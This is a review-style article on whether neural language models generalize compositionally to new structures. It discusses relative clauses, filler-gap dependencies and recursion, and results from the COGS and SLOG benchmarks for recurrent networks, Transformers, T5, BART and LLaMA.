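# Recursion and Filler-Gap Dependencies as Tests of Compositional Generalization in Neural Language Models

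## Relative clauses, gaps, recursion and what a held-out test shows

Compositional generalization is the ability to interpret a new combination correctly from known parts and known ways of combining them. An English speaker who understands "Noah saw the cat that froze" will also understand "The cat that froze smiled", even on first hearing it. A neural language model learns from example sentences and has no grammar written into it, so it may not generalize in the same way. Researchers have tested this since about 1990, often using relative clauses, nested clauses and questions.

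### The constructions

A relative clause modifies a noun, as "that froze" does in "the cat that froze". The verb "froze" needs a subject and has none beside it, but readers know that the cat froze. Linguists call the empty position a gap, the phrase that supplies its meaning the filler, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. An underscore can mark the gap, as in "the cat that __ froze". In "the dog that Max held __", the gap is where the object of "held" would normally be.

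Wh-questions, which open with a word such as "who" or "what", contain the same kind of link. In "What did Emma see __?" the filler "what" is the object of "see" but stands at the front of the sentence. The filler and the gap can be further apart, as in "What did Emma say that the cat found __?", where the gap is in a clause inside the main one.

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) is a set of English test sentences, each paired with a logical form, a formula that represents who did what to whom. The formula for "Emma saw the dog that Max held" includes the terms `see.theme(x1, x3)` and `hold.theme(x6, x3)`. Here x1 is the seeing, x6 is the holding, x3 is the dog, and "theme" marks the thing acted on. The word "dog" occurs once, but its variable is the theme of both the seeing and the holding. A model that omits `hold.theme(x6, x3)` has failed to connect "dog" to the gap after "held".

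The label "object relative clause" causes a good deal of confusion, because authors use it for two unrelated things. For Frank (2006), in *Strong Systematicity in Sentence Processing by an Echo State Network*, it means that the relative clause lacks its own object. Li and colleagues have a test called "RC object→RC subject", and there "object" is the role of the modified noun in the main clause. The two properties vary independently:

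| | Subject-gap relative clause | Object-gap relative clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object-modifying | Noah saw the cat that __ froze. | Emma saw the dog that Max held __. |
| Subject-modifying | The cat that __ froze smiled. | The dog that Max saw __ ran. |

Moving a relative clause from the object to the subject means going down a column. The gap stays where it was.

Recursion puts a phrase inside another phrase of the same type, and the process can repeat without limit. Tail recursion nests at the end, as in "Max knows that Mary knows that Emma cooks". Center embedding nests in the middle, with material on both sides, as in "the cat that the dog chased ran". Center embedding demands more memory because "the cat" has to be remembered through "that the dog chased" until its verb, "ran", whereas each subject in the tail-recursive sentence is followed immediately by its verb. Kim and Linzen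 (2020), in *COGS*, the dataset that SLOG extends, point out that tail recursion does not strictly require a recursive mechanism. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and therefore a fixed amount of memory, can handle it.

### Compositionality

The principle of compositionality says that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) restates the exact form that the logician Richard Montague gave this principle in 1970. For every syntactic rule F that joins expressions α and β into γ = F(α, β), there is a semantic rule G such that γ′ = G(α′, β′), where the prime marks the meaning of an expression.

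One syntactic rule joins a noun phrase and a verb phrase into a sentence. The corresponding semantic rule uses the meaning of the noun phrase, regardless of the phrase's length or contents. If "the cat" and "the cat that froze" are both noun phrases, either can be the subject of "smiled". Most of the experiments therefore rest on the prediction that a noun phrase with a modifier can appear wherever a plain noun phrase can, and that a reader can work out the meaning of the result.

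Compositionality alone does not determine which expressions belong to the same category. Kim and Linzen contrast a general rule for prepositional phrases, NP → NP PP (a noun phrase may consist of a noun phrase plus a prepositional phrase), with a rule that applies only to objects, NP<sub>obj</sub> → NP PP. A language with the object-only rule would be odd, but it could be fully compositional. The same choice between rules arises for relative clauses.

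Lexical generalization means handling a new word in a familiar structure. For example, a model must interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog" when its training data contains "hedgehog" only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but many other nouns as objects. Structural generalization means handling a new combination of structures, regardless of the words. If every relative clause in training modifies an object, then "The cat that froze smiled" is structurally new because its relative clause modifies the subject. Li and colleagues consider lexical generalization arguably easier, since simple slot-filling can solve it. Because 18 of the 21 test types in COGS are lexical, a model can have a high average score while failing completely on the structural ones.

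Relative clauses, questions and nested clauses suit structural tests for several reasons. A few rules generate an unbounded number of sentences, so no training set can list them all. Word order is also a poor guide to meaning. In "the cat that the dog chased ran", the noun nearest to "ran" is "dog", but the cat is the one that ran. Li and colleagues' main motive is that simple structures are much more common in natural language than complex ones. For example, gaps in subject and direct-object position outnumber gaps in indirect-object position ("the boy that Emma gave a cake to __"). A learner with the right rules could work out the rare patterns from the common ones without having seen them.

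### The argument before 2018

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argued that the mind could not be a connectionist network, the kind of model from which today's neural networks descend. Their central premise was that language is systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. Someone learning a language from an enormous phrase book could learn any entry without the rest, and so might know how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. This never happens to native speakers. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that both sentences consist of the same parts in the same structure, and that mental representations must have parts and structure too. They accepted that a network could implement such a symbol system, but denied that networks explain systematicity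 without one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity, the capacity to understand an unbounded number of sentences, and their opponents challenged the argument's reliance on recursion. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had replied that people are bad at center embedding, citing "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the difficulty to limited memory rather than recursion, since "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" is also recursive but easy to understand. Another connectionist proposal was that a parser could handle such easy sentences by capturing the local context of each phrase. Fodor and Pylyshyn countered with a wh-question in which a subject with three relative clauses separates "where" from its gap. People understand the question without much trouble, although nothing local connects "where" to the gap. I find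 no sign that this exchange changed either side's view, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves called the productivity argument moot and rested their case on systematicity.

Connectionists answered the challenge with quite a number of models, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether the models met it. In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley (1992) proposed grading networks by how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences. A network is weakly systematic if it handles new sentences after training in which every word occurred in every position open to it. It is strongly systematic if it also handles words in positions where they never occurred in training. Quasi-systematicity falls between the two and extends to embedded clauses, but only for words that already occurred in the same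 position in a simple sentence. Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic from early on. A child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, without ever having heard "otter" as a subject.

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences, some of which contained relative clauses. Such a network reads one word at a time and feeds its previous internal state back in with the next word. The vocabulary had 23 items, and training ran through four sets of 10,000 sentences in which the share containing relative clauses rose from zero to 25, 50 and 75 percent. In pilot work, the network failed when it got the full mixture from the start. After "boys who Mary chases", the trained network correctly predicted a verb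 for the main clause rather than an object for "chases", because "boys" already fills that role. Its internal encoding of depth degraded after about three levels of nesting, and degraded more for center embedding than for tail recursion.

This was impressive, but Elman generated the test sentences in the same way as the last training set. Hadley calculated that the 10 nouns and 12 verbs in the first training set allow at most 1,320 simple sentences. The network received 10,000, so almost certainly every word had appeared in every position. A second network, by St. John and McClelland, assigned correct meanings to 97 percent of 250 new sentences after training on 1,750 others. Each noun filled each position in 200 of the 2,000 possible sentences, so training could have missed one of these pairings only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences. A random draw will practically never produce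 that result, so random selection tests a network on new sentences with familiar patterns.

In 1994 Hadley proposed a stricter standard, under which a network must also handle words in new positions inside embedded clauses, and argued that no existing network met it. Phillips, in *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism*, also found no clear demonstration of it. *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning* then described a network that interpreted nouns in new positions, even though two-thirds of its nouns had appeared in training only as subjects or only as objects.

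Frank's grammar restricted female nouns such as "girl" to subject roles and male nouns such as "boy" to object roles in training. The test sentences reversed these roles and covered all four cells of the table above. Frank set a score of zero to the performance of a hypothetical network that had learned the training data perfectly but could not generalize at all. Only 0.38 percent of the individual scores fell below zero. The network's predictions were weakest when it had to choose a verb form after both a singular and a plural noun.

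Frank used a special type of network, but Brakel and Frank (2009), in *Strong systematicity in sentence processing by simple recurrent networks*, got a similar result with the standard type that Elman had used. They compared these networks with a model that predicts each word from counts of the preceding words, using the context length that turned out to work best for that model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the true probabilities, the networks averaged 0.906 on the test sentences and the counting model reached 0.792.

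So networks had met something close to Hadley's demand well before 2018, at least for word prediction. But his demand concerned words, and the networks had achieved what would now be called lexical generalization. Frank's training sentences already contained relative clauses on both subjects and objects, with subject and object gaps, and only the nouns were new to their positions. This left open whether a network could put a whole modified phrase in a new position, and what meaning it would assign to the result.

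### What a held-out test requires

A held-out test deliberately omits one pattern from the training data but includes its parts. A test of whether a model can extend relative clauses from objects to subjects needs training data with the individual words, relative clauses attached to objects, and plain noun phrases as subjects, but no subject with a relative clause, even one with different words. A single such example would show the model that the structure exists, and the test would start to become one of lexical generalization. The same problem arises for a model pretrained on ordinary English text, which contains such subjects even if the experimenter leaves them out of later training.

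Removing a pattern from the training data can accidentally remove something else. If relative clauses modify only objects, they occur only late in the sentence, and a model may associate them with late word positions. Li and colleagues therefore added free-standing phrases such as "the cat that Liam fed" to the data, which put a modified noun at the beginning without making it a subject.

If the model passes, memorized sentences cannot explain the result, and a baseline like Brakel and Frank's can rule out familiar strings of neighboring words. The experimenter may then infer that what the model learned covers the new combination. Showing that the model contains a rule such as NP → NP RC, where RC stands for a relative clause, takes evidence from inside the model. Passing also does not show that the model has learned the limits of the generalization. Kim and Linzen include only cases in which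 the generalization is legitimate, whereas a learner of English also has to discover that "Emma donated the museum the book" is wrong. Their test would not penalize a model that accepted such sentences.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the general rule and the rule confined to objects fit the training data equally well. A model can therefore learn the training data fully and still fail the test. In that case, the failure shows that the model tends toward the narrower rule, a tendency that might change with more varied data, and some researchers think it unfair to penalize a model for it. A model can also fail because the required output is longer than any in training or because the formulas use an awkward convention. A single failed test is evidence about a particular model with particular training and a particular output format. An experimenter would have to vary the training and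 the output format before attributing the failure to the architecture.

Models are usually compared with human learners, but the evidence about those learners is less direct than one might expect. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite work by Steven Pinker indicating that children never go through a stage of treating subject and object noun phrases as different in structure. But children do hear some modified subjects. In a corpus of speech to children, Kim and Linzen counted 13 declarative sentences with a prepositional phrase on the subject and more than 100 with one on the object, along with many free-standing phrases. When they wrote, no one had tested whether people who had never heard a modified subject would extend modifiers to subjects.

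## COGS: moving a prepositional phrase from object to subject

In the training sentences of COGS, prepositional phrases modify objects but never subjects. Kim and Linzen generated the sentences from a probabilistic grammar, in which each rule has a probability. The training set has 24,155 examples, nearly all sentences paired with logical forms. The held-out tests cover 21 types of generalization with 1,000 sentences each, and a model has to learn all 21 from the same training set. Of the three structural types, two nest clauses or prepositional phrases more deeply than the training data does, and the third moves a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject.

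### The test and the first results

One of the lexical types also moves something from object to subject, which makes it a good comparison:

| | Training | Held-out test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical | Henry liked a cockroach. | The cockroach ate the bat. |
| Structural | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |

The logical forms for the structural pair are:

```
Noah ate the cake on the plate.
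*cake(x3); *plate(x6); eat.agent(x1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x1, x3)
AND cake.nmod.on(x3, x6)

The cake on the table burned.
*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)
```

An asterisk marks a noun preceded by "the", and `cake.nmod.on(x3, x6)` means that the cake is on the plate. Each variable's number is its word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. Kim and Linzen sort the terms by these numbers, so the term for the prepositional phrase follows the verb's terms in the first formula and precedes the verb's term in the second. The second order never occurs in training, and an output is correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly. *ReCOGS* (2023), a later revision of the dataset, attributes part of the difficulty to details like these.

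Kim and Linzen trained two kinds of network from scratch. LSTMs are a later form of the recurrent network Elman used. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, let each word's representation draw directly on the other words. Both kinds were right 96 to 99 percent of the time on new sentences with familiar patterns. Across the 21 held-out types, the Transformer averaged 35 percent, an ordinary LSTM 32 percent, and an LSTM that reads in both directions 16 percent. They scored 87, 51 and 28 percent on the "cockroach" type, and all three scored zero on the prepositional-phrase type.

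Among the lexical types, the Transformer scored 99 percent on passive sentences with verbs it had met only in the active, but zero on three others. One of these used the name "Paula" as a subject when the training data contained it only as an isolated word. The model probably failed on these three types because each word had only one training example. With 100 examples per word, the three scores rose to between 23 and 89 percent. The extra examples did not help with the prepositional phrases, where the score stayed at zero. A Transformer almost five times as large had a lower average over all types, although its scores varied widely from run to run.

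Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, then tried many Transformer designs, changing how the model represents word positions, letting it copy words from the input, varying its size and making its layers share weights. Every version that generated the formula symbol by symbol still scored zero on the prepositional-phrase transfer. Other versions only labeled each input word, for example with its role and the word it depends on, and a fixed procedure assembled the formula from the labels. The best of these reached 29.9 percent, though a simpler one stayed at zero.

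### Pretrained models and other kinds of output

All these models learned English from COGS alone. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, took BART and T5, two Transformers already pretrained on large amounts of text, and trained them further on COGS. BART averaged 91 percent on the lexical types and T5 averaged 97 percent, but both scored zero on the prepositional-phrase transfer. This is surprising because ordinary English text often has subjects with prepositional phrases. Whatever the models had learned about them did not carry over to writing the formulas. Sentence length cannot explain the result, because the test sentences for this type are no longer than the training sentences.

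Two parsers did far better, scoring 93 and 78 percent. Both predict a tree for the sentence and compute the formula from it, so they have the principle of compositionality built in. One sequence model, which writes its output symbol by symbol as BART and T5 do, scored 100 percent, but it was also trained on additional examples generated with a grammar.

In one error, T5 parsed "The baby on a tray in the house screamed" as saying that the baby screamed a tray. Its formula contained `scream.agent(x2, x1)` and `scream.theme(x2, x4)`, although "scream" takes no object. The formula also put the verb at x2, which is the position of "on" and is where the verb would be if the subject were just "the baby". T5 had applied the pattern of a training sentence with a modified object.

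Yao and Koller considered whether the formulas themselves were to blame, so they made versions of COGS with other outputs. In one, the model writes the sentence's syntax tree. In another, it writes the sequence of word classes, such as determiner, noun and verb. In a third, it answers a question in English, such as "What was burned?" The scores on the prepositional-phrase transfer, in percent, were:

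| Output | BART | T5 | Comparison system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical form | 0 | 0 | 93 (the better of the two parsers) |
| Syntax tree | 0 | 5 | 84 (a parser for syntax) |
| Word classes | 0 | 0 | 92 (a lookup of each word's most frequent class) |
| Answer to a question | 99 | 100 | 100 (a model that marks where the answer starts and ends) |

The scores of zero for labeling word classes are the oddest result here, because the task needs hardly any understanding of structure. A lookup table gets 92 percent. T5 labeled "on" as a verb in the sentence about the baby, although it had plenty of evidence that "on" is a preposition. It apparently reproduced a familiar sequence of classes as a whole. The failure seems to come from difficulty producing unfamiliar outputs at least as much as from difficulty interpreting sentences.

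The near-perfect answers to questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the answer is always an unbroken stretch of the sentence and a model can find a subject well enough by taking everything before the verb. Yao and Koller therefore wrote harder questions about sentences such as "Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and slept", where the tense of "slept" matches "said" and shows that Oliver slept. When the test used a combination of tenses missing from the training data, BART answered 37 percent correctly and T5 16 percent.

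Translation is a more natural task, and its output doesn't allow a shortcut like that one. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2024) introduces an English–Japanese dataset modeled on COGS. The Japanese was generated by rule so that each sentence has exactly one accepted translation. A Transformer trained from scratch on 43,800 sentences correctly translated 99.3 percent of new sentences with familiar patterns, but only 11.9 percent of sentences in which a prepositional phrase had moved to the subject. So the failure also occurs without logical forms, though slightly less severely.

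The model did much better when adjectives were moved to the subject, scoring 68.4 percent. Kumon and colleagues think word order explains the difference. An adjective precedes its noun in both English and Japanese, whereas a prepositional phrase follows its noun in English and its Japanese translation precedes the noun. Relative clauses also change sides, and the model scored only 1.2 percent when they were moved to the subject.

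Kumon and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2, a large pretrained language model, on the same sentences, and it correctly translated 93.6 percent of the sentences with a prepositional phrase on the subject. They note that Llama 2's pretraining data may have included this structure. But such exposure cannot fully explain the result, since BART and T5 were also pretrained and still scored zero on COGS.

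### Looking inside the model

BART and T5 each have an encoder, which turns the sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which writes the output from those vectors. To find out which half fails, Yao and Koller froze BART's pretrained encoder and trained small classifiers to recover the sentence's structure from its vectors. When their training data included some sentences with modified subjects, the classifiers recovered every semantic role in 82 percent of such sentences and every phrase in 85 percent. With random vectors in place of BART's, the figures were 25 and 1 percent. The encoder therefore preserves the necessary information.

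Yao and Koller conclude that the decoder fails to use the syntactic information in the encoder's vectors. A further experiment supports this conclusion, since BART still scored zero on the formulas when its input was the correct syntax tree instead of the plain sentence. But even the simple classifiers that read the encoder's vectors scored zero on modified subjects when they were trained only on the original data, in which only objects are modified. The problem may therefore lie less in the decoder's design than in what any component learns from this training set.

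In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) examined which information a Transformer uses. They trained small models from scratch on 80,000 sentences. Some models learned to translate the sentences into Japanese, and others learned to convert them into logical forms. All the prepositional phrases in training modified direct objects. In one test they modified subjects instead ("The friend in the room broke a cup"), and in another they modified indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat").

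Their method has two steps. In the first, they look for a subnetwork, a subset of the model's connections that does better on the test than the whole. A learned mask switches some connections off and leaves the others as they were. They train the mask on part of the held-out sentences and measure accuracy on the remainder:

| Percent correct | Indirect object | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, whole model | 47.0 | 0.0 |
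| Translation, subnetwork | 91.4 | 57.0 |
| Logical form, whole model | 55.3 | 0.1 |
| Logical form, subnetwork | 91.2 | 12.4 |

The mask was fitted to examples of the new structure, so the subnetwork scores don't come from a held-out test in the usual sense. They suggest that the trained model contains much of a solution, but that its other connections suppress it.

In the second step, a causal intervention, Kumon and Yanaka erase one kind of syntactic information from the model's internal activations, layer by layer, until no linear classifier can recover it. They erase either constituency (where phrases begin and end) or dependency (which words depend on which), and can restrict the erasure to one structure, such as modifiers of indirect objects. If accuracy then falls, the model was using that information.

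Erasing all constituency information reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero. Erasing all dependency information did the same, except in translation. For indirect objects, Kumon and Yanaka reasoned that a compositional solution must use the information that a phrase modifies the indirect object, so erasing only that information should also reduce accuracy to zero. Accuracy fell, but much less than that. They conclude that the subnetwork relies partly on syntax and partly on a non-compositional method, which they do not identify. In translation, the subnetwork had learned this other method by about the 200th of 500 passes through the training data, while the part that depends on syntax kept improving.

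On sentences with modified subjects, erasing information about those subjects lowered the subnetwork's accuracy almost as much as erasing all constituency information, so its correct answers did depend on the relevant structure. Erasing information about modified direct objects *raised* its accuracy considerably, especially for logical forms. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork had overfitted to modified objects, and that this interfered with a general ability to handle modifiers on both subjects and objects. If the subnetwork had learned only the narrow rule NP<sub>obj</sub> → NP PP, the erasure would not have improved its accuracy.

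The argument for a non-compositional solution depends on how cleanly the method erases information. If some information about indirect objects survived in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect, the remaining accuracy could still come from syntax. Kumon and Yanaka reply that erasing all syntactic information reduces the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero in most cases, so little can be hidden in that form. They also found that the erasure mostly spares other knowledge, since accuracy in translating single words fell by at most seven points.

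In the last experiment, the training data also included relative clauses on both direct and indirect objects. Accuracy on prepositional phrases moved to indirect objects rose by about 40 points, and erasing the corresponding syntactic information removed most of the gain. Given a hint that direct and indirect objects accept the same modifiers, the model seems to have learned a more compositional solution.

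### What has changed since 2025

The zero scores from 2020 to 2022 are no longer good evidence that Transformers cannot make this generalization. Moisio and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on versions of COGS with more kinds of noun phrase, but still without a prepositional phrase on any subject. Accuracy on sentences with a prepositional phrase on the subject rose from about 2 percent to 92.4 percent. They also note that most of the evidence for an inherent weakness in the architecture came from COGS and its variants.

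Published COGS averages for newer pretrained models can be misleading. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models with seven to eight billion parameters. The models scored 81 to 82 percent overall with ordinary training and 83 to 84 percent with added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a correct complete answer. But a model that got only the lexical types right would score 86 percent, because they make up 18 of the 21 types. These averages therefore don't show whether the models can move a prepositional phrase to the subject.

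The transfer also remains hard for some systems that are not sequence models. A parser in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), which learns its rules from the training data, scored 100 percent on all 18 lexical types and solved two of the three structural types, but scored zero on the third, the prepositional phrases. Its rules specify which side of the verb a phrase belongs on, and the COGS training data provides no rule for a modified noun phrase to the left of the verb.

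## SLOG: moving a relative clause from object to subject

COGS has one test that moves a modifying prepositional phrase to a new place in the sentence, and SLOG extends this test to relative clauses. In the training data, relative clauses modify objects, as in "Noah saw the cat that froze". The model is then tested on relative clauses that modify subjects, as in "The cat that froze smiled". Li and colleagues expected relative clauses to be harder than prepositional phrases because the model also has to connect the modified noun to a gap.

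### The training data

SLOG tests 17 types of structural generalization, three of them from COGS, with 1,000 sentences per type. The types form four groups: nesting to new depths, modified nouns in new roles, gaps in new positions, and new kinds of wh-question. A single training set of 32,755 examples is used for all 17 types. Most of these examples come from COGS. Li and colleagues generated about 8,500 others from a probabilistic grammar and added some single verbs and free-standing phrases. SLOG uses the COGS vocabulary plus "who", "what" and the relative pronoun "that", which begins every relative clause.

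These training examples bear most directly on the test:

| Kind of example | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Object-modifying relative clause, subject gap | Liam saw the boy that __ ate a cake. |
| Object-modifying relative clause, object gap | Liam saw the cat that Emma held __. |
| Free-standing phrase | the cat that Liam fed __ |
| Plain subject | The cat ran. |

Objects with a relative clause are as common in the training data as objects with a prepositional phrase, so any extra difficulty with relative clauses does not come from having fewer examples.

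In the COGS training set, modified nouns occur only late in a sentence, a flaw that *ReCOGS* pointed out. Li and colleagues added the free-standing phrases to address this, 100 with relative clauses and 100 with prepositional phrases. Together they make up only 0.6 percent of SLOG's training set, so they give a model weak evidence that modified nouns can occur elsewhere.

The training data contains some subjects modified by relative clauses, but only inside other relative clauses. One of the training examples for nesting is "Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased", where "the horse that the dog liked" is the subject of "chased". The held-out pattern is therefore only a relative clause on the subject of a main clause. The training data gives some evidence that a noun with a relative clause can be a subject, which makes failure on this test more surprising.

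Two later papers describe SLOG's training data incorrectly. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) and *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* both state that SLOG uses the COGS training set and that this set contains no relative clauses or wh-questions. If this were true, models would have to interpret a construction they had never seen in any position. But SLOG's training set is larger than that of COGS, and Moisio and colleagues quote a SLOG training sentence with a relative clause: "Emma sold a sandwich that the boy gave Emily to the girl."

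### Deriving a new formula from familiar parts

Two training sentences contain nearly everything a model needs to interpret "The dog that Max saw ran". These are the three sentences with their logical forms:

```
Training: Emma saw the dog that Max held.
*dog(x3); see.agent(x1, Emma) AND see.theme(x1, x3)
AND dog.nmod(x3, x6) AND hold.agent(x6, Max) AND hold.theme(x6, x3)

Training: The cat ran.
*cat(x1); run.agent(x2, x1)

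Test: The dog that Max saw ran.
*dog(x1); dog.nmod(x1, x4) AND see.agent(x4, Max)
AND see.theme(x4, x1) AND run.agent(x5, x1)
```

The first step is to isolate the meaning of "the dog that Max held". In the first formula, `see.agent(x1, Emma)` and `see.theme(x1, x3)` describe what Emma did. Four terms remain without them:

- `*dog(x3)` introduces a particular dog, named by the word at position 3.
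- `dog.nmod(x3, x6)` links the dog to the event that modifies it, the holding, whose verb is at position 6. The label "nmod" stands for "noun modifier".
- `hold.agent(x6, Max)` makes Max the one who holds. Names have no variables in this notation.
- `hold.theme(x6, x3)` fills the gap after "held" with the dog.

The second step adapts these terms to "the dog that Max saw". The verb changes from "held" to "saw", which the model has learned from the main clause of the first sentence. "Dog" is now at position 1 and "saw" at position 4, so x3 becomes x1 and x6 becomes x4. The result is `*dog(x1)`, `dog.nmod(x1, x4)`, `see.agent(x4, Max)` and `see.theme(x4, x1)`.

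The third step adds the main verb. A model can learn from "The cat ran" that the subject of "ran" is the agent of the running. The subject of the new sentence is the whole phrase "the dog that Max saw", and a phrase takes the variable of its main noun, here x1. Since "ran" is at position 5, the last term is `run.agent(x5, x1)`, which makes the dog the agent of the running as well as the theme of the seeing.

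The free-standing phrases make the derivation even shorter. By the same conventions, the formula for "the cat that Liam fed" is `*cat(x1); cat.nmod(x1, x4) AND feed.agent(x4, Liam) AND feed.theme(x4, x1)`. Apart from the words, this is identical to the beginning of the new formula, including the numbers and the order of the terms. A model that has learned these phrases only has to add the term for "ran". Its success then depends largely on whether it fills that term with x1 or with something closer to the verb, such as `Max`.

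### Scoring

Plain exact match, the usual score for COGS, penalizes differences in order and numbering that do not affect the meaning. Li and colleagues therefore use reformatted exact match, which sorts the terms alphabetically and renumbers the variables in both the expected formula and the model's output before comparing them. Their example is the question "What did the baby eat?", where a question mark in the formula stands for the thing asked about:

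```
Expected:           eat.theme(x4, ?) AND eat.agent(x4, x3) AND baby(x3)
Output:             eat.agent(x3, x6) AND eat.theme(x3, ?) AND baby(x6)
Both, reformatted:  baby(y2) AND eat.agent(y1, y2) AND eat.theme(y1, ?)
```

The choice of score makes a large difference for LLaMA, a pretrained language model from Meta. On subject-modifying relative clauses, it scores 3.4 percent by plain exact match and 29.5 percent after reformatting. Nearly nine in ten of the answers counted as correct after reformatting therefore had the right content but an unexpected order or unexpected numbers. Reformatting raises T5's score only from 0.0 to 0.2 percent on these clauses and from 0.0 to 0.8 percent on subjects with prepositional phrases, so strict scoring does not explain its failures.

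### Results

Li and colleagues tested a small Transformer trained from scratch, with two layers each in its encoder and decoder, and fine-tuned T5 and the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They trained each model five times. All three scored over 99 percent on new sentences with familiar patterns. Their average scores on modifiers in new roles, in percent, were:

| Modifier and new role | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
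| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative clause on subject | 0.0 | 0.2 | 29.5 |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0.0 | 0.8 | 28.9 |
| Relative clause on indirect object | 34.8 | 36.6 | 55.0 |
| Prepositional phrase on indirect object | 42.5 | 53.8 | 71.2 |

Relative clauses were harder than prepositional phrases by 8 to 17 points when they modified indirect objects, but there was almost no difference when they modified subjects. On subjects, two of the models failed with both kinds of modifier, and LLaMA did about equally well with either.

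LLaMA was pretrained, so its score does not come from a true held-out test. But T5 was also pretrained and scored almost zero. All of these models are small by present standards, so their scores are poor evidence about the largest models of 2026.

### Subject position, intervening words and the end of the clause

The averages for indirect objects conceal large differences between constructions. Li and colleagues give these scores for relative clauses, in percent:

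| Type of sentence | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fish was given to a cat that slept. | 72.0 | 74.2 | 97.1 |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat that slept. | 27.0 | 38.9 | 72.7 |
| Emma gave a cat that slept a fish. | 7.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A cat that slept ate a fish. | 0.0 | 0.2 | 29.4 |

Subject position can't be the whole obstacle, because when the relative clause modifies an indirect object (third row), T5 does no better than on subjects and LLaMA does much worse. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, found something similar for prepositional phrases, using a version of COGS with simplified formulas. Small Transformers trained from scratch scored about 20 percent when the phrase moved to the subject and 13 percent when it moved to the recipient, as in "Emma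 gave a cat on the mat a fish". Adding modified recipients to the training data left the score on subjects practically unchanged, at 22 percent, so these models seem to learn about modifiers separately for each position.

Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to distance. They argue that Transformers tend to link a verb to a nearby noun, and that the hard constructions are those where a noun phrase unrelated to the verb intervenes. In "A cat on the mat froze", for example, "the mat" comes between "cat" and "froze". This explanation fits the prepositional phrases well, but not "A cat that slept ate a fish", where "cat" is the only noun before either verb. A model that simply took the nearest preceding noun as the subject would get this sentence right.

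Other test sentences have an intervening noun, such as "Max" in "The dog that Max saw ran", and Li and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two kinds. But T5 got only about 2 of the 1,000 test sentences right, and the Transformer trained from scratch got none, so neither can have done well on any sizable group of sentences. These two models therefore fail even without an intervening noun. LLaMA's correct answers could be mostly on sentences without one, but the published scores aren't detailed enough to tell.

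The third row of the table raises the same problem. The only noun between "gave" and "a fish" is "cat", which does have a part in the giving. The training data has the same pattern in "Emma gave a cat a fish". A relative clause between a subject and its verb is not entirely new either. In the nested training example about Eva, "that the dog liked" separates "horse" from its verb, "chased".

The models may instead have trouble finding where the relative clause ends. In the first two rows of the table, the relative clause ends the sentence. In the last two, the main clause continues after it, and the model has to work out which words belong to the main clause. A prepositional phrase has an easier end to find, because it is normally complete once "on" has its noun phrase, whereas a relative clause may end after its verb, after an object or later still.

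If the problem is finding where a relative clause ends, relative clauses should be much harder than prepositional phrases when the following words could belong to either clause. LLaMA's results fit this explanation. In "Emma gave a cat that slept a fish", the phrase "a fish" could at first sight be the object of "slept", and LLaMA scores 0.3 percent on such sentences, compared with 36.3 percent when the modifier is a prepositional phrase like "on the mat". After a modified subject, the next word is a verb, which can't belong to a relative clause that already has one, and LLaMA scores about the same with both kinds of modifier. The explanation works less well for T5 and the Transformer trained from scratch, since both fail on modified subjects, where the end of the clause is easy to find.

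The training data also contains some sentences in which the main clause continues after a relative clause. In "Emma sold a sandwich that the boy gave Emily to the girl", "to the girl" belongs to "sold". Moisio and colleagues quote this sentence because it is ambiguous. The relative clause could also end after "to", which would mean that the boy gave Emily to the sandwich and Emma sold the girl to it. They found only a few such sentences and don't think they affect the results much.

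Wh-questions help separate these difficulties from the general difficulty of combining two structures for the first time. The wh-questions in the training data contain only unmodified nouns, but all the models scored above 80 percent on questions like "Who ate a cake on the table?", which combine a question with a modified object. On questions with modified subjects, like "What did the cat on a table see?", T5 and the Transformer trained from scratch scored near zero and LLaMA about 5 percent. The models can thus make some new combinations but rarely this one. In the second question, however, the main verb also comes after the modifier, so the result doesn't show whether the subject position or the continuing clause causes the errors. The two are hard to separate in English because a modifier on a subject nearly always comes before the main verb.

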